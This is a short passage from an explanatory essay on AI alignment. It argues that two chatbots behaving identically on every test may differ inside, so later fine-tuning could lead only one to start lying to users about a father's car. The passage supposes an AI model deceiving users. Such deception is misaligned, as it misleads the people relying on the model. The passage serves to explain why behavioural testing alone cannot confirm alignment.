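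The hardest case is a pair of bots that behave alike in every situation anyone can arrange but work differently inside. They are equally aligned by the behavioural definition, but the same new examples could affect them differently, as with Yang and Park's geometry networks. If the company fine-tuned both bots again on next year's chats, only one might start lying about the father's car.
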